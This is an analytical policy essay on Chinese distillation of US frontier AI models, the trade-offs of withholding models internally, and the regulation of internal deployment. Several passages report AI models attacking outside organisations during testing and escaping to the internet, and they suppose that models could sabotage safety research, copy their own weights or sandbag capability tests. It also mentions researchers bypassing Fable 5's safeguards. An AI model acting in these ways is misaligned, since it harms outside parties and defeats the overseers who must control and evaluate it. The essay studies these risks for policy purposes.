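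Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the counts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a Washington think tank that favours stronger action, describes Anthropic's earlier figures as allegations.

The US government has made similar accusations. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

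Some details in the advisory are hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after the original R1 and V3. The agencies may mean later versions. They also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable was available for three days in June and again from July 1, and Moonshot announced K3 in July. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable's answers only late in K3's training. Anthropic's September report describes only one attempt to take data from Fable, by Zhipu.

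The companies Anthropic named in February had not responded when TechInformed published its article. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba did not respond to the Global Times in June. The newspaper instead quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

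### How much distillation helps a follower

Nobody has measured how much of Chinese models' performance comes from distillation. Anthropic wrote that Chinese progress depends on it "in significant part". In response, Lambert argued in Interconnects that distillation was probably not crucial to Chinese developers' achievements in the later stages of training.

Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thought this was enough to improve a model meaningfully, since the comparable dataset for the open model Olmo 3 had 20 billion. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Many exchanges probably repeated earlier text or served other purposes, but the scale is now well beyond what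 Lambert assessed in February.

The best independent estimate comes from Epoch AI, which calls it a weak guess. Epoch thinks distillation could let a follower reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute, but doubts it could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. The reduction varies a lot by subject. In one comparison, distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score by several times on graduate-level science questions and by a factor of a hundred or more on mathematics.

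The earlier formula can convert this guess into months. With ten times the follower's compute, the leader is about ten months ahead. If distillation helps the follower as much as tripling its compute would, the lead falls to about five months. If it helps as much as a fivefold increase, the lead falls to about three. Ending distillation entirely would then add five to seven months to the Chinese delay. These estimates are rough because distillation cannot replace every experiment or all of the reinforcement learning.

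Benchmark scores do not show how much of a model's capability its developer copied and how much it developed itself. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese academics have found signs of distillation from Western models in Chinese ones, but detecting distillation is easier than measuring its effect. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained small models with and without a teacher model's reasoning, then used the difference to judge whether a suspect model had been distilled. The test identified every distilled model at a 2% significance level. Repeating it for a frontier model would require training several comparison models, and the result would still not show how good the suspect model would have been without its teacher.

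A model trained on another model's answers can sometimes outperform it. Claude Sonnet was once Anthropic's best model partly because it had learned from versions of the larger Opus, according to Lambert. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) cites the hacking ability of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as another example. But a rival has to wait until the teacher model is available, and then needs time to collect its answers and train on them. Collection can start quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

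### Other ways capability spreads

A rival can also benefit from knowing that something works, because it then knows which expensive experiments are worth running. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. A developer can reveal that something works without selling anything, as Anthropic did when it published Mythos Preview's scores.

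Published research helps leaders as well as followers. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and DeepSeek has published methods that American companies can use. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying ideas does much to close a large gap in compute. A follower also has to get an idea working and train a new model, and the leader keeps advancing in the meantime.

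Open weights give away more than hosted access does. Anyone who downloads them can see the probabilities behind each answer, study the model's design and build directly on the model. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that Chinese developers' practice of publishing code and weights helps them stay near the frontier despite their shortage of compute. American companies use this work too. Thinking Machines, for example, trained its Inkling model partly on text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

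Employees who change jobs take with them knowledge that companies rarely publish, such as which promising ideas failed. Researchers move both ways between the United States and China, but the United States probably gains more than it loses. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

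Theft of the weights would be far worse for the leader than any of this, because the thief would have the whole model and could remove its safeguards. A trillion weights at one byte each would fit on a portable drive. In 2023, the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked online soon after Meta shared them with approved researchers. No theft of a leading closed model has been publicly confirmed. Keeping a model internal protects it from distillation, but not from a thief inside the company's network.

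### Whether the complaint is fair

Chinese developers and some Western researchers object that everyone distils. Frontier companies routinely train small models on their own larger ones, and academics have long trained models on answers from ones they don't own. Companies' terms of service usually forbid using their models to build competing ones, but Lambert knows of no action against small developers who did so. The Zyphra researcher adds that Western companies in effect distil from people, by paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies could do the same, though at greater expense.

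But those experts agree to the work and get paid. The Chinese companies allegedly used false identities and stolen payment cards to get around a refusal to sell to them. That complaint holds even if distillation is ordinary.

The other objection is that American developers also trained on work they had not paid for. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The judge had ruled that training on books could be lawful but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. By similar reasoning, a distiller might be free to train on Claude's answers if it had obtained them honestly. American developers therefore have a stronger case when they complain of fraud than when they argue that learning from somebody else's text is theft. Neither point changes how far distillation shortens the American lead.

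### Keeping distillers out

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it does not offer Claude, including China. A Singapore company that is 60% owned by a Chinese parent loses access, while one with a Chinese investor holding 40% may keep it. Honest companies will comply, but the rule does little against companies that hide their owners. Anthropic says MiniMax later set up a reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax.

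Anthropic can require customers to prove their identity when their accounts look suspicious. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that supplies forged documents and recruits people in poor countries to pass checks in person. Most of its customers want Claude for ordinary work, and some pay 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because resellers earn extra by selling customers' conversations to AI developers.

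Software can look for unusual patterns, such as thousands of accounts sending similar prompts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts, or more than 800 per account. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts instead of banning them one at a time. It also shares what it learns with competitors and cloud companies, since a distiller blocked by one company may move to another.

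Zhipu's researchers gave up trying to distil Fable's hacking ability because of its safeguards, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. The safeguards protected Fable, but Zhipu could still learn from whichever strong model had the weakest protection.

The US agencies also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting a model's reasoning could make it much less useful for training while keeping the answers correct. The method can also leave a hidden signature in the student model, which would help prove which model it learned from. If developers instead give suspected distillers worse answers, they will sometimes mislead honest customers, as Anthropic risked doing when Fable secretly gave weaker help.

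The government has mostly issued warnings. In April 2026 the White House promised to share information, help develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation attacks. Anthropic has asked Congress to make clear that such attacks are illegal, which suggests that existing law leaves some doubt.

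A stronger step would be to punish the companies. In June the Commerce Department was reportedly preparing to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid a dispute with Beijing. The listing would have made it harder for DeepSeek to buy American goods, but might not have stopped it from using Claude through a reseller. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by September China was threatening countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

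## Weighing withholding against release

A company can fully protect a model against distillation only by selling no access to it. Companies already use each new model internally before giving anyone else access, so in practice they decide how much longer to wait and who gets access first. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

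Those who favor waiting longer to release models argue that rivals learn from public models, that nobody can misuse a model they cannot access, that defenders can prepare before attackers do, and that safety researchers gain time. Each argument depends on conditions that often do not hold, and waiting also has drawbacks.

### How much a delay adds to a lead

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a rival working alone would need 12 months to match a company's best internal model. It could instead wait for the public release and copy the model, which takes 6 months from the release date. The rival takes whichever route is faster, so its lag behind the internal frontier is the smaller of two numbers:

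lag = min(time alone, release delay + time to copy).

| Release delay | Delay plus copying | Rival's lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 9 months | 15 months | 12 months |

If the company lengthens its delay from 3 months to 9, the lag rises only from 9 months to 12. During the last three months of the delay, customers go without the model but the rival is not slowed any further.

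A competing release or theft can also reduce the benefit of withholding a model. If another American company releases an equally good model after 3 months, the rival copies that one, and its lag stays at 9 months however long the first company waits. If the rival steals the weights in the first week, its lag is close to zero.

The essay *America First* suggests that a rival working alone may need much longer than this. If Chinese developers depend heavily on public American models, slower American releases might slow AI progress everywhere, even without a treaty, and American companies would keep their lead. In the example, a rival that needed 36 months alone would lag by the full 15 months after a 9-month delay. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from public American ones, which nobody has done reliably. The evidence on distillation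 suggests that copying saves Chinese developers some months but that they could get quite far without it. If so, the first few months of delay are worth more than later ones.

The example also keeps the two routes separate. A real rival does its own research while it waits and then copies what it lacks, so its lag may be shorter than either number.

### Paying for the next model

A company that withholds its best model gives up revenue that could pay for compute, but it also frees chips for its researchers that would otherwise serve customers. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) thought $100,000 of compute might do AI research that would cost $1,000,000 in salaries. At that rate, a developer would do better to use its chips for research than to serve customers.

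That calculation works only while the developer can keep buying chips. Suppose two companies each use half their compute for research, and one doubles its research compute by no longer serving customers. If its total compute then stops growing for lack of money, while the other company's grows fivefold a year, the second company catches up in research compute in about five months. Investors can replace customer revenue for a while. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that plans to sell nothing before it has built a safe superintelligence, relies entirely on investors. A company that spends almost $10 billion a quarter on compute would find it harder to do so.

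Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Competitive advantage came up in 12 interviews as a reason to keep models capable of research internal, scarce compute in 10, and fear of spreading the capability in 6. Financial pressure to release them came up in 10. A start-up founder thought secrecy was less likely than people assumed because "holding a model back is expensive".

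Seventeen of the 25 people interviewed expected companies or governments to reserve more of the most advanced coding and research models for themselves. They disagreed more about whether AI companies would release models that could substantially speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. The interviewers had invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have thought about the subject more than most. So far the financial pressure to release has mostly outweighed the reasons to withhold, since Anthropic's public models were only about two to five months behind its internal ones in late 2026.

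### Misuse by outsiders and insiders

The simplest argument for withholding a model is that criminals without access to it cannot use it to create attacks. This argument is strong when the model is unusually good at hacking, but the protection lasts only until somebody else offers a similar model. Open-weight models have taken six to seven months to catch up with the frontier in cyber capabilities, and their developers cannot withdraw them after release.

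Withholding a model does not address the risk from people who already have access to it. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, for research and testing. Anthropic used one such version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helped people plan work in virology. An employee with access to a helpful-only version, or someone who bribes or threatens that employee, can use a more dangerous model than any customer can. But a company can vet and monitor a few thousand employees far more closely than hundreds of millions of users.

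Theft is a weaker objection to withholding than it first appears. Delaney and colleagues think outsiders would find the weights of an internal model no easier to steal than those of a public one, and possibly harder. But the theft of an internal model would do more damage, because most defenders would face abilities they had never seen, whereas they could already have used a public model and tested their systems against it.

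A withheld model can also do harm without any human intending it. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's unreleased prototype took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both incidents happened during testing, so withholding the models from release would not have prevented them. Internal models may also have access to training systems, security controls and the company's own code. A misbehaving model with that access could sabotage safety research or copy its own weights to another computer.

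Customers and outside researchers find faults that a developer misses. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to have weaker incentives to make internal models safe, because faults in those models don't lose them customers or damage their reputation. A company can invite testers without releasing the model, as OpenAI did when it gave METR three weeks with GPT-5. This is the better way to test the most dangerous abilities, since a public release lets attackers look for the same faults. But it is a poor substitute for release when looking for ordinary failures, because millions of people will use a model in ways that a few testers won't anticipate in three weeks.

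### Defenders outside the circle

Giving defenders a model first works if they can repair their software, and users can install the repairs, before attackers get a comparable model. If attackers need eight months to get one, a browser maker that fixes its bugs in one month and updates its users automatically has plenty of time, but a water utility that needs 14 months to replace its control software is exposed for six months, even if its supplier had the model on the first day.

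Organisations without access to a withheld model still benefit when a partner with access repairs software they use. But they get no help with programs they wrote themselves, which many hospitals and factories have. A repair can also put those who install it late at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

A developer choosing partners naturally starts with companies it knows, whose software runs on billions of devices. This is efficient, but it leaves out most foreign governments and small firms, which cannot easily show what they would have done with access. Adding them would help, though every new organisation brings more employees who could leak answers or sell access. Anthropic responded by widening access in stages as it improved its safeguards. Making those still without access wait longer is justified only if it also delays attackers,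 and the lag example suggests it may not.

### Whether waiting gives safety researchers time

If a company delays a release by three months, its safety researchers have three more months to study the model before the public gets it. Meanwhile, the rest of the company can use the model to build a stronger one, which may then arrive sooner.

A company that only delays its releases has not slowed its development, as an example from Stix and colleagues shows. They describe a company whose algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year. If an internal model raises that to nine times, the company makes a year's progress in six months. A three-month release delay would then hide what used to be six months of progress. The example ignores shortages of chips for experiments, which would slow progress.

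To gain time for safety, the company has to limit its own use of the model. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a company produced a better internal model every six weeks, a 14-day wait could lengthen that interval to eight weeks, and a 60- to 90-day wait to between 15 and 19 weeks. The actual increase would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

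A company that withholds a model also has to use the extra time well. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Withholding a model may ease that commercial pressure by removing the launch date, but companies would still compete to build the next one.

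### Power through sole use

Most people judge a company's power by what it sells. If a company kept its best model for itself, it would gain power from being able to do things nobody else could, and outsiders might not notice. In Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers most often raised concerns about power concentration and fast progress out of public view.

AI research is the most likely first reason for a company to withhold its strongest model. Stix and colleagues describe a company that goes from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions by running copies of its model. If those copies improve the next model, the company's advantage grows, and selling access would help competitors improve their models too. Stix and colleagues think revenue from selling access could become trivial compared with what the company could gain from this research.

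The company could also use the model in other markets. If only one firm had a model that could find promising drugs or predict share prices, it might earn more by making drugs or trading shares than by renting the model out. It would then compete with its former customers, who would have weaker models. The proposal by some insiders to sell only products made with the best models would push AI companies in this direction. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives a more ordinary example, in which a company could let an internal model study everything its users do and feel, and use the results to keep them online longer.

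In security, a government is the more worrying sole user. Suppose an intelligence agency gets a model that finds vulnerabilities months before anyone else does. It can report them so that companies fix them, or keep them for spying. The agency has reasons to keep some, and people who do not know the model exists cannot object. A model described as "internal" may still be available to government agencies, since Field and colleagues' participants generally used the word to mean only that the public had no access. The possibility that governments would not let a company keep such a model to itself came up in seven of the interviews. One researcher at a frontier company predicted that "the FBI would raid them". Such intervention would take the power away from the company, but might simply transfer it to the government.

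Stix and colleagues give the strongest warning, that undetected power of this kind could disrupt democratic institutions. That would require one organisation to keep a large lead over all the others for some time. In late 2026 the five leading American developers had broadly similar amounts of compute, and a competitor often released a comparable model within months, so at present a developer has sole use of the best model only briefly. That period could become much longer if AI-driven research widened the gaps, and the public would have trouble telling, because benchmark scores for released models would not show it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues for specific reporting on internal models partly for this reason.

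Release does not fully solve the problem either. A company that sells hosted access can still cut customers off, and publishing the weights would also give power to hostile governments and criminals.

### What the law covers

Most AI law applies when a company releases a model. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires companies to publish a transparency report only when they deploy a frontier model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. But the law also partly covers internal use. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review the plan's safeguards before they deploy a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every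 three months.

Kwon and Casper note that the law does not define "extensively". The state also receives summaries without the underlying test data and cannot independently check them. Delaney and colleagues add that the law requires a company to follow its own plan but sets no minimum standard for that plan. A company could start using a model and replace it with a stronger one between two summaries.

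SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also protects certain employees who report dangers, which may be California's best chance of learning about an internal model before something goes wrong. New York's RAISE Act is nearly the same, but it sets a 72-hour limit for most incidents, includes a register of large developers, and doesn't protect whistleblowers. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

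Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, considers it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts an AI system on the market or into service, and Article 2(6) exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. An AI company could try to fit most of its internal work into one of these exemptions.

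Kwon and Casper read both exemptions narrowly. Under Article 3(11), a company can put a system into service "for own use", so a model that writes production code every day has arguably left the testing stage. They also think that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models is product development rather than pure science. Even on this reading, regulators would learn little in advance. The EU's code of practice requires a detailed report when a company places a model on the market, but for a model that stays internal, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures.

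The European Commission may soon test these arguments. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October 2026 and is preparing formal investigations that could begin in December or January, Stanciuc reports, citing Bloomberg. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research. Lawyers contest that, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was already on sale, so the Commission may have an easier case over that model than over the other, a prototype.

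The United States has no federal law of this kind. Kwon and Casper examined the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a September 2025 bill that would forbid deployment by developers who do not comply with its evaluation programme. It defines deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would not apply to a model used only internally. Officials could demand a developer's code and weights, but they would first have to know that the developer had a model that warranted the demand.

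*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more recent proposals. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards, but it would also let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would reach furthest into internal use, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

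If a licence applies only at release, a company that expects a long or hostile review may keep the model, use it for research and sell the results. The public would be safer from misuse of that model, but the licensing rule would give the company another reason to keep its most powerful work hidden. Nuclear and drug regulation avoid this by starting earlier. Kwon and Casper point out that inspectors work on site at American reactors, and that drug companies send their trial plans to regulators before testing begins.

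Ordinary liability law can in principle apply when a company's internal model harms an outsider, whether or not an AI statute applies. Amodei thinks obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from this liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but adds that liability alone is not enough. A court can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster.

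### Between full release and full secrecy

Developers and governments have several options between releasing everything and releasing nothing.

| Option | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | The public gets most of the model's abilities without the most dangerous ones | Rivals can copy whatever is public |
| Delayed release | Partners can repair software and testers can look for faults | Beyond a certain point, it adds nothing to the lead |
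| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders can check how the company uses its models | Without a law, the company can limit their access |
| Agreed limits on capability | Competitors slow down together | The limits need a reliable measure and a way to catch cheating |

Tiered access has the smallest downside for the public. In the lag example, if the company releases the model's general abilities at once and reserves its hacking ability for vetted users, a rival trails by 6 months in general ability and perhaps 12 in hacking. This separation is imperfect because a student model trained on general answers may also become better at hacking. Choosing the vetted users also gives the company considerable power over other people's security, so it should publish its criteria and let rejected applicants appeal.

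A delay works best when it has a specific purpose and an end date, such as giving software makers 60 days to fix the security flaws a model has found. If the developer cannot name anything that will be different after another three months, waiting that long probably keeps the model from customers for very little benefit.

Embedded evaluators are meant to show outsiders what happens inside the company, which neither withholding nor releasing a model does. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them, and that monitoring without enforcement usually fails. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at around $400,000, he writes, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. If Anthropic or its investors pay the evaluators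 competitive salaries instead, the evaluators depend on the people they are checking.

Karpf is right about enforcement. Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's report, which shows how little an evaluator can insist on when it works at a company's invitation. The problem of who pays evaluators is easier to solve, since a regulator could charge all developers a fee and hire the evaluators itself. Amodei's proposed law would make embedded evaluators compulsory.

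The administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. According to Basu, the one-page accord that six companies signed in September 2026 sets out four layers of checks, including independent oversight by the board and evaluators from outside the company. Trump called it "morally binding". Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who visits occasionally will learn less than an evaluator who works inside the company, but even occasional audits would be new for some companies.

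Of the four options, only agreed limits directly answer the objection that rivals will release anyway. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals and nobody could verify that it had slowed.

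Companies would also have to agree on what to limit. Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits in November, but the measure OpenAI favours, pretraining loss, doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit based on tests of dangerous abilities would address the risk more directly, though a model might deliberately do badly on the tests. A limit on training compute is easier to check, but it would reward companies for finding more efficient methods, which could make the limit obsolete within a year or two.

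The agreement would have to cover internal models as well as released ones. If it limited only releases, each company could comply while using a much stronger internal model to build the next one. Evaluators would therefore need access to training systems and records of internal use. If the agreement extended to Chinese developers, they would have to accept similar inspections. American companies could begin without China, but they would give up part of their lead.
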